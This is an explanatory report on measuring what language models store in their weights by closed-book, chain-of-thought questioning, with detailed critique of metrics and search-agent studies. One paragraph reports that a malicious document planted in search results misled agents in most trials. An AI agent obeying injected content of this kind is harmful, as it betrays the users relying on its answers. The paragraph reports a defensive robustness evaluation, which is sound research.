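# Chain-of-thought answers without retrieval as a measure of what a language model knows

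## What is parametric knowledge, and why test it without retrieval?

Parametric knowledge is the information a language model stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. Researchers usually measure it by asking the model factual questions, without giving it a search engine or documents, and counting the correct answers. Many now let the model reason in writing before it answers, and treat a correct answer as evidence that the fact is in the weights.

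One question used by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can arrive at the answer, Oasis, in several ways. Its training text probably included articles about Oasis, and adjusting the weights to predict that text may have left the fact in them. Alternatively, a program around the model can search the web and paste a page into the prompt, and the model copies the name from the page. Fetching outside text in this way is called retrieval. The model can also combine the two sources. If the page names the band only as "Liam Gallagher's band", the model gets the link to the club from the page and the name Oasis from its weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which describes a system built to combine the two sources, calls the weights parametric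 memory and the outside text non-parametric memory.

Nobody can tell from the word "Oasis" whether it came from the model's weights or its prompt. We also can't assume that a model uses a page just because the page is in its prompt. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Barack Obama is the current US president, and that answers incorrectly when the supplied text conflicts with this. The paper's survey of earlier work found that question-answering systems often answer from their weights instead of the supplied text.

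Shaier and colleagues describe asking questions without any context as the standard way to measure what a model holds internally, and they define "known" knowledge as the questions it answers correctly in this setting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, recommend running the same questions with the weights alone, with offline retrieval and with online retrieval, to separate the model's abilities from the information it was given. Several benchmarks test only the weights. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) consists of short factual questions for models without tools. The parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has 2,104 questions. Its makers confirmed that all the answers appear in Wikipedia, so a model had at least a fair chance to learn them.

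Removing retrieval shuts out outside text and nothing else. The question itself stays in the prompt, and questions carry hints.

### The terms of the test

A closed-book question is one that the model must answer with no retrieval and no supporting text. The Boardwalk question becomes open-book if the model has access to Wikipedia. A direct answer to it is "Oasis". A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its answer, such as "The Boardwalk was a Manchester club, and Oasis started out in Manchester in the early 1990s, so the answer is Oasis." An instruction such as "think step by step" can elicit it. Many newer models also have a built-in reasoning mode, in which they write such text without being asked, and users can switch this mode on or off in some of them.

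Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The solve rate is the share of tries that come out right: if two answers in ten are "Oasis", it is 0.2. A related measure, pass@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With n samples of which c are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

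where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For two correct answers in ten, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78. The same ten answers can therefore make a fact look mostly absent or mostly present.

Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer after some tidying, typically lower-casing and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces. "Oasis." passes and "Oasis, from Manchester" fails. Abstention means declining to answer, as in "I don't know", and researchers differ on how to count it. Calderon and colleagues divide correct answers by correct plus incorrect ones and leave abstentions out. Suppose a model answers eight times, with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. Their rule gives 4/6, or 0.67, which clears their threshold of more than 0.5. Counting the abstentions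 as failures gives exactly 0.5, which does not. (Such cases are rare in their data: under 5% of responses fall outside the correct and incorrect labels.)

### Three senses of "the model knows it"

There is no agreed definition of knowledge for language models. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared five philosophical definitions with how researchers in the field use the word, and found the usage haphazard. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. Three senses matter most for measurement.

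In the first sense, the weights encode the fact, whether or not any question brings it out. Detecting this without relying on the model's answers requires looking inside the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a candidate answer was correct. For each question, they then measured the fraction of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the classifier scored the correct answer higher. If the only correct candidate outscores three of four wrong ones, the fraction is 0.75. For 9% of questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The experiment used a single phrasing per question, so another phrasing might have brought some of these answers out.

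In the second sense, a model knows a fact if it can produce it under some prompt, at least some of the time. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collect seven responses per question, one by always taking the most probable next word and six by random sampling, and count the fact as known if any of the seven is right. In their example, a model is asked for the largest planet in the solar system. If its most probable answer is Saturn but at least one sample is Jupiter, they label the fact "weakly known". An evaluation that used only the most probable answer would count it as unknown.

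In the third and strictest sense, a model knows a fact only if it produces it reliably, however it is asked. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Calderon and colleagues require a model to answer four questions about each fact correctly, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played its first gig, and who played their first gig at the Boardwalk). Models often succeed in the first direction and fail in the second, a pattern known as the reversal curse.

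Here is how the Boardwalk fact fares under each sense, for four invented models.

| What the model does | Encoded? | Producible under some prompt? | Reliable across prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never names Oasis, but a classifier on its activations ranks Oasis first | Yes | No | No |
| Names Oasis when the prompt includes the surrounding article, and fails on the bare question | Yes | Yes | No |
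| Answers correctly in every phrasing and both directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has no record of the gig, and guesses the most famous Manchester band it can find | No | Yes | No |

Reliable production implies production, but production does not always imply storage, although the first three rows suggest that it does. In the last row, a lucky guess counts as production even though the model has not stored the fact. Philosophers have generally refused to count guesses as knowledge, though for different reasons. Among the accounts that Fierro and colleagues review, Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, and Robert Nozick holds that it is not justified.

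### From fill-in-the-blank to the closed-book exam

The practice of testing language models for facts took shape in 2019, when the leading models were better at filling in missing words than at conversation. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing word. On 41 kinds of Wikidata relation, the largest version of Google's BERT model ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average. A conventional system that extracted facts from text, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. BERT's result was striking because nobody had trained it to store facts, but Petroni and colleagues cautioned that it might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

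They also noticed that the wording of the gap sentence changed the score, and argued that their test therefore gave a lower bound on what the model knew. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) focused on this problem in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* A model may have learned a fact from sentences quite unlike the experimenter's, so it may fail under one wording and succeed under another. They collected alternative wordings from Wikipedia and by automatic paraphrase. For religion, replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised accuracy by 60 percentage points. Over all relations, with no change to its parameters, the smaller BERT scored 31.1% with the original hand-written prompts and 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts. It scored 52.6% if a fact counted as known whenever any one of the prompts succeeded.

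The lower-bound argument is sound only if the model's correct answers reflect stored facts. A strategy of always naming the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0% on the same test. More than half of the correct answers about people's native language, for example, were "French". When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, that strategy fell to 2.2%, while BERT with the hand-written prompts still scored 22.8%. So BERT was doing much more than naming the most common answer. Still, some of its correct answers could have been guesses, and a count that includes guesses is not strictly a lower bound on stored facts.

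The exam metaphor came from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compared a system that looks things up to a student in an open-book exam and called its own task "closed-book question answering". The researchers fine-tuned T5 models on each dataset's training questions, then had them answer new ones from the weights alone. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion, and to 60.5% after extra training on filling in names and dates. On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, their best model scored 35.2%, against 41.5% for the best retrieval system they compared it with.

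Even these figures were probably too low. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the automatic scoring had rejected. Twenty were correct but worded differently ("April 15th" for "April 15"), and another 20 were correct but missing from the reference list.

### Why chain of thought became the test

A model that answers directly can get a question wrong even if it has stored the relevant facts. On a multi-hop question, which requires combining several facts, it may know each fact but fail to combine them. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) distinguished remembering the details from using them to answer a question, and proposed asking models to recall the relevant knowledge explicitly. Chain-of-thought prompting, which spread in 2022, gets models to do roughly this.

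At first, chain of thought did little to improve answers given without retrieval. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared a system that alternated reasoning with Wikipedia lookups against chain of thought without lookups, which represented the model's internal knowledge. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, chain of thought scored 29.4% and direct answers 28.7%. On the fact-checking set FEVER, chain of thought did slightly worse than direct answers, at 56.3% against 57.1%. Taking the most common answer from 21 separate chains helped more, raising the scores to 33.4% and 60.4%. One version of the system used agreement among these chains to decide when to search, switching to Wikipedia if the most common answer got fewer than half the votes.

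The better argument for chain of thought came from models trained to reason. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights fixed. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Yet most of the questions needed only one fact (903 of the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified are labelled single-hop), and the more complex questions showed no clear sign of benefiting more. Direct answers therefore seem to have missed facts that the same weights could produce. On the lower-bound argument, an evaluator measuring what the weights contain should prefer the condition that recovers more of it.

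A score from the reasoning mode still depends on how the model is prompted. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step, and concludes that such models do not, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling knowledge.

### The proxy and its two errors

In this report, "the proxy" is the working rule that a correct closed-book answer given after a chain of thought counts as parametric knowledge. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this rule to search agents, which are models that can decide to call a search tool. It samples several answers to each question without search and labels the question solvable with parametric knowledge if the share of correct answers reaches a set threshold.

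With this rule, the evaluator infers what a model's weights store from whether its output matches a reference answer, under one prompt, one scoring rule and some number of tries. This can credit the model with a fact it does not store, because the model guessed the answer or worked it out from other facts. When Yao and colleagues read 50 correct chain-of-thought answers, they found that 14% rested on invented facts or faulty reasoning. The evaluator can also miss a stored fact, because the prompt, the reasoning or the sampling failed to bring it out.

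Remedies for the second error tend to make the first one worse. More reasoning makes it easier for the model to deduce an answer, which is why Calderon and colleagues switch thinking off when they test whether a fact is encoded. More samples give the model more chances to guess. If a model picks at random among 20 plausible answers, its solve rate will be about 0.05, but its pass@10 will be 0.40 and its pass@100 above 0.99. For one of their two question sets, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) therefore used only relations with many possible answers, where a hundred random guesses would seldom include the right one.

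## How is the test run, and what are its results used for?

To run the test, researchers need a model, a set of questions and a reference answer for each question. They end up with a label for every question: the model knows the answer, or it doesn't. Details vary, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Take away the search tool and any documents, leaving only the question and some instructions.
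2. Tell the model to reason from its own knowledge, and to put its final answer between markers so that a program can find it.
3. Collect one answer, or sample several.
4. Extract the final answers and compare them with the reference.
5. With several samples, compute the solve rate and compare it with a threshold.
6. Label the question "known" if it passes and "unknown" if it fails.

Lin and colleagues go through all six steps in AdaSearch, their method for training search agents. They use two slightly different prompts. To select training questions, they tell the model to "use only your internal knowledge" and not to assume that it has tools or documents. They sample ten answers per question and take 4,096 questions that the model usually gets right and 4,096 that it usually gets wrong. When they label these questions later in training, they use a shorter prompt that asks for step-by-step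 reasoning and then an answer. This prompt doesn't mention internal knowledge, but the model has no other source of information. If a model that has learned to search tries to do so anyway, they insert a reminder to rely on its own reasoning, and the model tries again.

For each question they compute the solve rate

p = (1/K) · Σ 1[answer k contains a reference answer],

where K is the number of samples and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A question counts as solvable with parametric knowledge if p is at least ρ, a threshold that they set to 0.5. The matching is lenient: the reference only has to appear somewhere inside the extracted answer. They chose this rule because they wanted to know whether the model could solve the problem, and didn't want to penalize it for formatting.

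The choice of matching rule can change the label. Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question ten times, with four answers of "Oasis", two of "the band Oasis" and four of "The Stone Roses". Lenient matching gives p = 0.6, so the model is labelled as knowing the answer, while exact match gives p = 0.4 and the opposite label. However, lenient matching would also wrongly accept "Oasis or The Stone Roses".

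### Teaching a model when to search

Developers mainly use these labels to train search agents. Each search takes time, costs money, and can bring misleading or malicious pages into the prompt. Developers want an agent to search only when its own knowledge isn't enough, so they need examples of questions it can and can't answer without searching.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced an early version of such labels in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models*. They had two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, answer each training question twice, once with passages from Wikipedia and once without. They put a question among the model's "knowns" if the answer without passages was at least as good, and among its "unknowns" if the passages improved the answer. They dropped questions that the model got wrong both ways.

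Lin and colleagues assign a label without looking at the answer the model gives with documents. For single answers marked right or wrong, the two schemes compare as follows.

| Without documents | With documents | Wang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Known | Known |
| Right | Wrong | Known | Known |
| Wrong | Right | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wrong | Wrong | Dropped | Unknown |

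The schemes differ only in the last row, which changes the meaning of "unknown". Wang and colleagues use it to mean that retrieval helped, while Lin and colleagues use it to mean that the model failed on its own, whether or not retrieval would help.

Wang and colleagues then tried four ways to predict a new question's label before answering it. One was to ask the model, "Do you need additional information to answer this question?" Another was to find the most similar training questions and go by their labels. With InstructGPT, the similar-question method averaged 68.2% over five datasets, compared with 66.4% for a system that always retrieved and 65.5% for one that reasoned without retrieval. Asking the model directly gave 65.8%. All the differences are small, but the model's record on similar questions was a better guide to whether retrieval was needed than its answer to the direct question.

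Predicting from the question alone can also fail completely. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) trained a classifier of this kind on MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-hop questions, to choose between no retrieval, one round of retrieval and several rounds. It sent 959 of 1,000 test questions to several rounds and none to no retrieval. A system that always used several rounds scored slightly higher, with 27.3% exact match against the classifier's 26.4%. When a model knows the answers to very few questions in a dataset, it is hard to do better than always retrieving.

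AdaSearch uses its labels in a second stage of training. In the first stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers with and without a search engine. The researchers then sample answers from the resulting model, label the training questions, and train the model to reason about whether it knows enough to answer and to finish with "yes" or "no". The finished agent answers from memory after a "yes" and searches after a "no".

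It matters which version of the model supplies the labels. Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with a method that used labels from the model before reinforcement learning, and they suspect that this method suffered because solve rates changed during training. Reinforcement learning without search, for example, raised the average closed-book score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.0% to 29.6%. Some of that gain may come from better recall, facts learned from the training questions, and tidier answers. Whatever the cause, labels made before training are out of date afterwards.

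### Grading the decision to search

To test whether an agent searches at the right times, Lin and colleagues also need to label whether the model knows the answer to each test question. For training, they sample many answers and match them leniently. For evaluation, they use a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable next word, and require an exact match. If the agent answered without searching, they grade that answer to get the label. If it searched, they prompt it again without search and grade the new answer. If the reference answer is "Oasis", a model that usually replies "the band Oasis" would therefore be labelled as knowing the answer in training but not in evaluation.

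They treat "search not needed" as the positive class, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Agent doesn't search | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without search is right | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Answer without search is wrong | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

False negatives are the needless searches. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of unsearched questions that the agent got right. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of questions it could answer alone on which it refrained from searching. The search-decision F1 score combines them:

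F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A lucky guess counts as a good decision under this scheme, since the label depends only on whether the answer was right.

Lin and colleagues first applied the measure to two models with 7 billion parameters, averaging over seven question sets. One was Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. It reached 39.4% exact match, but it searched on every question, including the 27.6% that it could answer correctly without searching. It had no true positives, so its F1 was 0. The other model was trained with reinforcement learning but had no search engine, and it got 27.6% of the questions right and the rest wrong. The share of known questions is the same for both models, which is slightly odd because the procedure labels each model from its own answers.

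The F1 for the second model needs correcting. A model that never searches has no false negatives, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 27.6/(27.6 + 72.4) = 0.276. The formula then gives

F1 = 2 · 0.276 · 1 / (0.276 + 1) ≈ 0.433,

or about 43, while Lin and colleagues report 27.6. Their figure is the precision. Averaging over datasets can't explain the gap, because their main results contain the same discrepancy on each dataset separately: every method that never searches has an F1 equal to its exact-match score. With accuracy a, the F1 of such a method should be 2a/(1 + a), which is larger than a unless the model gets everything right or everything wrong.

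The correction doesn't change the ranking, but it narrows AdaSearch's lead. Recomputing F1 on each of the seven datasets and averaging gives 36.2 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without search, where the paper reports 23.1, and 44.0 for the Llama model, where it reports 29.6. AdaSearch scored 54.0 with Qwen and 60.6 with Llama, so its lead over a model that never searches is 17 or 18 points rather than about 31.

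F1 also has a weakness as a measure of decisions, because a model that makes none still scores 44. Lin and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages how often the agent refrains from searching when search isn't needed and how often it searches when it is. An agent that always searches scores 50, as does one that never searches. AdaSearch scores 76.3 with Qwen and 76.9 with Llama, which is better evidence that it has learned something about when to search.

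The threshold ρ has no natural value, and the results depend on it. When Lin and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, so that fewer questions counted as known, the Qwen agent searched more often (1.21 times per question, up from 1.08) and answered slightly better (36.8% exact match, up from 36.0%), but its F1 fell from 54.0 to 46.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 hardly changed the results. With only one sample per question, F1 was still 52.1. The researchers think one sample represents the rest fairly well because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more uniform.

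With the Qwen model, AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and scored about 2 points lower on exact match. When the researchers planted a malicious document in the results of the agent's first search, the attack succeeded 76.7% of the time against AdaSearch and 91.7% against Search-R1. AdaSearch searched on fewer of the questions, so it saw fewer malicious documents, but it isn't known to be better at resisting them.

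### Counting needless searches

A multi-hop question may take three searches, only one of which is needless, and a single label for the whole question would not show this. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested each search separately, using Search-R1 and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, on four sets of multi-hop questions. For each search, they took everything the agent had written up to that point and added the sentence "I will use my own knowledge to answer this query", with an instruction on how to mark the answer. The agent then continued without searching. Another model, QwQ-32B, judged whether its answer was equivalent to the one it had reached with search. The two answers were equivalent in 20.2% of R1-Searcher's search steps and 27.7% of Search-R1's.

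In their main text, Wu and colleagues describe these as steps that the agent could have answered correctly without searching. But according to their appendix, they counted steps where the two answers agreed and didn't check either answer against a reference. If an agent wrongly believes that a film came out in 1963, finds a page with the same error, and answers 1963 again, the search is counted as needless even though the agent didn't know the date. If an agent would have given the right date from memory but answers wrongly after reading an inaccurate page, the search isn't counted as needless, even though the agent would have done better without it. The share of steps that the agents could have answered correctly alone may therefore be higher or lower than the reported rates.

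Agreement is still reasonable to count for someone who wants to save money on searches, because a search that leaves the answer unchanged was a waste either way. It is less suitable as a measure of knowledge, partly because the text that the agent continues from includes the documents from its earlier searches. If the first search returned a page that also answers the second query, the agent can copy the answer from that page. Wu and colleagues' definition of over-search allows for this, since a search is needless under it if the agent could have answered from its internal knowledge and the preceding steps together. Some of the 27.7% may therefore depend little on knowledge stored in the model's weights.

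The 27.7% is a share of search steps on multi-hop questions, while the 27.6% that Lin and colleagues found for Search-R1 is a share of whole questions on a mixture of datasets. The two figures also rest on different tests of whether search was needed, so their closeness is a coincidence and the first does not confirm the second.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the opposite mistake, failing to search when it was necessary. For each step without a search, they asked a stronger model, GPT-4o, for a reference answer and checked whether the agent's answer matched. It didn't match in 63% of these steps for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. This method treats GPT-4o's answers as correct, so when GPT-4o is wrong, an agent's correct answer is counted as a mistake. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the agent lacked a fact, since it may have had all the facts and reasoned badly.

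One check doesn't depend on what the model knows. Some datasets record how many facts each question requires, and an agent that searches more times than that may be searching too much. Search-R1 exceeded the number on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and R1-Searcher on 10.6%, which fits with Search-R1's higher rate of needless searches. But Search-R1 answered most of those questions wrongly (42.4 of the 51.2 percentage points), so many of its extra searches may have been repeated attempts to find something it had failed to find at first.

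### Finding out what a model believes

Researchers who study conflicts between a model's memory and the documents it is given also need the test. They have to find out what the model answers without a document before they can show it one that contradicts its memory.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models closed-book questions and had them write a short passage of background information with each answer. They took the passage to be the model's parametric memory. ChatGPT, for example, named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal* and wrote a few sentences about his career, but the producer was Otto Preminger. Xie and colleagues kept such wrong answers, arguing that they are stored in the parameters too, and discarded only the questions to which a model replied "Unknown".

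The test therefore measures something closer to belief than to knowledge, and the model's beliefs are often wrong. On PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, GPT-4 answered 50.8% correctly and 48.7% incorrectly. Measuring belief makes sense for a study of conflicts, since a document can contradict a false belief just as well as a true one. But it is unclear whether a wrong answer was stored in the weights at all. ChatGPT may have learned the claim about Ransohoff from its training text, or it may have made it up when answering because he was a film producer of the right period.

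Xie and colleagues used two checks to filter out weakly held answers. First, a separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. Second, they showed the passage back to the model that had written it, asked the question again, and removed the question if the answer changed. On PopQA, Llama2-70B changed its answer least often, in 2.3% of cases, and Vicuna-33B most often, in 16.6%. A changed answer is good evidence that the model had no firm belief, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it had one. Xie and colleagues' main finding was that models readily accept a coherent passage even when it contradicts their earlier answers, so a model would presumably also accept a passage it had made up. Asking again without the passage, perhaps in different words, would have been a stricter check.

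Other conflict studies use correct answers to select questions. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) defines a "parametric-knowledge answerable subset" of questions that a model answers correctly without documents. Accuracy on this subset therefore starts at 100%. When the researchers added passages with false information, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 32.5% on multi-hop questions and 28.5% on single-hop ones.

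Most of the drop under false passages probably occurred because the passages overrode what the model knew, but the drop overstates how much knowledge they overrode. The same experiment included comparable questions with passages that supported the correct answer, and the model's accuracy on those was only 85.7% for multi-hop questions and 94.0% for single-hop ones. So even with supporting passages, the model missed up to a seventh of the questions whose answers it was counted as knowing. Some of its original answers may have been lucky guesses that it didn't repeat once the prompt changed, and the additional text may also have distracted it.

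### Checking that a benchmark needs retrieval

A benchmark for search agents isn't much use if models can answer its questions from memory, so benchmark users often test models with search turned off as a control.

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, ran such a control in a study of agents in which one model splits a question into parts, others search for the parts, and a last one writes the answer from their reports. The researchers wanted to know how large the splitting and searching models need to be, so they needed a writer that wouldn't fill gaps in the reports from its own memory. They gave two candidates the 3,869 test questions without any reports. DeepSeek scored 36.65% exact match and Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%. They concluded that DeepSeek's training data overlapped substantially with the benchmarks (contamination) and chose Qwen3-32B as the writer.

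They had already tried to remove questions that models could answer from memory, by excluding 256 of the original 4,125 that the first model answered without requesting a search. Most of those came from PopQA. But 36.65% of the remaining 3,869 is about 1,400 questions, over five times as many as they had excluded. Lin and colleagues found that agents often search for things they could have answered without searching, so excluding only the questions an agent answers without a search removes only a small part of what it could answer alone.

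The control also affects how to interpret the scores with search. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash working as a single agent with a search tool scored 37.24% on these questions. Cai and colleagues don't specify which version of DeepSeek they used for the control, but if it was this one, search added only 0.6 points. Qwen3-32B gained 12.8 points from search, rising from 18.58% to 31.38%. DeepSeek's score of 37% with search is therefore weak evidence of how well it searches, although search may have corrected some of its answers and spoiled others.

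Qwen3-32B also answered 18.6% of the questions correctly without any reports. Cai and colleagues take this low score as confirmation that its correct answers depend on the reports. But their best complete system scored 42.5%, and up to 18.6 of those points could come from questions that the writer can answer alone.

The score can't show whether DeepSeek was contaminated, meaning that it saw the benchmark's own questions and answers in training. A model can also answer correctly without retrieval because it learned the facts from other text, such as the Wikipedia articles that these questions draw on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is roughly nine times the size of Qwen3-32B, and larger models tend to do better on closed-book questions, as the T5 models did in 2020. The 18-point gap could come from size and broader training, from contamination, or from both.

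When Cai and colleagues choose a writer, it doesn't matter why a model knows the answers, because one that learned them from Wikipedia would ruin the experiment just as surely as one that memorized the test. To show contamination, researchers need other evidence. If they have access to the training data, they can search it for the benchmark's questions. Otherwise, they can write new questions about the same facts and compare the scores. A model that had merely memorized the old questions should do much worse on the new ones, while a model that had learned the facts should do about as well. The new questions must match the old ones in difficulty and clarity, because wording alone can change whether a model produces a fact.

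## Does a correct answer show that the fact was stored?

A correct answer is good evidence of a stored fact only if the model was unlikely to get it right in some other way. There are at least five other ways, and they are much easier on some questions than on others.

A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact, by deriving it from other facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reproduces a question about who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana turned ten if she had been born three years earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled that she was born on 1 July 1961, worked out that she would have turned ten on 1 July 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. It had presumably stored her birthday and the terms of British prime ministers, but hardly any text would contain the answer to this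 question.

A chain of thought can also narrow down the candidates. A model that has stored only that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club of the early 1990s can reduce the possible bands to a handful. If five remain, including Oasis, and the model picks one at random, it will answer "Oasis" one time in five.

A third way is to guess the most common answer. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in its training text. The answer doesn't depend on the name, so it will be correct for everyone who was born in London.

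A model can also guess the correct answer from a name. If it says that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, it may have stored her birthplace or guessed it from her Swedish-sounding name. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) makes a similar point about guessing from Enrico Fermi's name that he was born in Rome, and adds that a good model should make educated guesses about facts missing from its training data. Such guesses are useful, but they make it harder to measure what the model knows.

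Finally, a model can guess the right answer to a question that has only two possible answers. If the question is whether the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, a model that guesses at random will be right half the time, and a model that tends to say "no" will usually be right if the answer is no.

A chain of thought helps a model derive answers and narrow down candidates, but it doesn't stop the model from favouring common answers. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model worked letter by letter, and the rule alone determined the answer, but its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded text was. It did better when the answer was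 a word like "mariner" than when it was a string like "xcbrouw". GPT-4 is an old model and this wasn't a test of factual knowledge, but if the same thing happens with factual questions, reasoning will help most where the answer was already easy to guess.

### Consistent answers about people who don't exist

Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completes correctly. Other researchers had used these facts to study how the model recalls what it has stored. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of the correct answers (42%) probably relied on shortcuts such as the sound of a name. They also judged 365 (30%) unlikely to be memorized, because the subjects were too obscure. The two groups may overlap. The 42% is roughly the share of correct answers that are weak evidence of storage, not the share that were guesses, because the model may have stored some of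 the 510 facts and also been able to guess them.

Asking a question in several ways and counting only consistent answers helps to remove random guesses, but it can leave guesses based on a name. Saynova and colleagues put computer-generated names into their sentences and collected answers that were among the model's top three for at least five phrasings. With Llama 2 13B they collected 9,224 such examples, covering 2,062 invented facts. The model can't have stored anything about these people. Its answers were consistent because every phrasing contained the same name, with the same associations.

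### Two ways to score 52%

A simple formula separates stored facts from other sources of correct answers:

A = e·r + (1 − e)·g

The score, A, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Its weights encode a share e of the facts, and it recalls a share r of those. Its success rate on questions whose facts it hasn't encoded is g. (If the model fails to recall an encoded fact but guesses it anyway, the answer counts towards r.) Here are two models with invented numbers.

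| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded (e) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Encoded facts recalled (r) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Success on the rest (g) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers from encoded facts, e·r | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| Correct answers without them, (1 − e)·g | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Score (A) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Model 2 has stored one and a half times as many facts as Model 1 but is worse at recalling them, and their scores don't distinguish the two models.

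The score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has stored, even when most of its correct answers rest on stored facts. The share that do is e·r/A, which is 92% for Model 1 and 95% for Model 2, but it is high only because both models have encoded most of the facts. Suppose the questions are harder and a model has encoded only a tenth of the facts, with r = 0.80 and g = 0.10. It then gets 8% of the questions right from stored facts and 9% right without them, so more than half of its correct answers are guesses or deductions. "Known" labels are least reliable on difficult question sets, which are the ones developers of search agents tend to care about.

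The value of g also varies between questions. It can be close to zero for an obscure date and above one half for a yes-or-no question.

### Facts that can't be worked out

Zhao and colleagues argue that a model can't arrive at certain facts it never stored, however long it reasons. They call these arbitrary facts, following earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, and give a specific person's birthday as an example.

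Let c be a question with m candidate answers, and let Y be the correct one. The fact is arbitrary if every candidate is equally likely to be correct,

Pr[Y = y | c] = 1/m for every candidate y,

and the answers to different questions are independent. Learning one person's birthday then gives no help with anyone else's.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Training produces a model M, whose weights may or may not contain information about Y.
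2. Some procedure puts queries to M. Each query can depend on the question and on M's earlier replies.
3. Each reply depends only on M and the query.
4. The procedure produces a final answer Ŷ from the transcript T of queries and replies.

This covers a long chain of thought, and it covers taking a majority vote over many samples. In both cases, nothing after the first step has any access to the correct answer except through the weights. The final answer therefore can't contain more information about Y than the weights do:

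I(Y; Ŷ | c) ≤ I(Y; T | c) ≤ I(Y; M | c).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

Pr[Ŷ ≠ Y | c] ≥ 1 − (I(Y; M | c) + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday, m is 365 if we ignore leap years. If the weights contain no information about the birthday, the inequality implies that the model is wrong at least 88% of the time. This limit is loose, since a model with no information would be wrong 364 times in 365. With two candidates, the limit is zero, which any error rate satisfies.

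For birthdays, then, the argument supports treating a correct answer as good evidence that the model had stored the date. With g at 1/365, even for the model that had encoded only a tenth of the facts, 97% of correct answers would come from stored facts. The length of the reasoning wouldn't matter either, since reasoning can only bring out information already in the weights.

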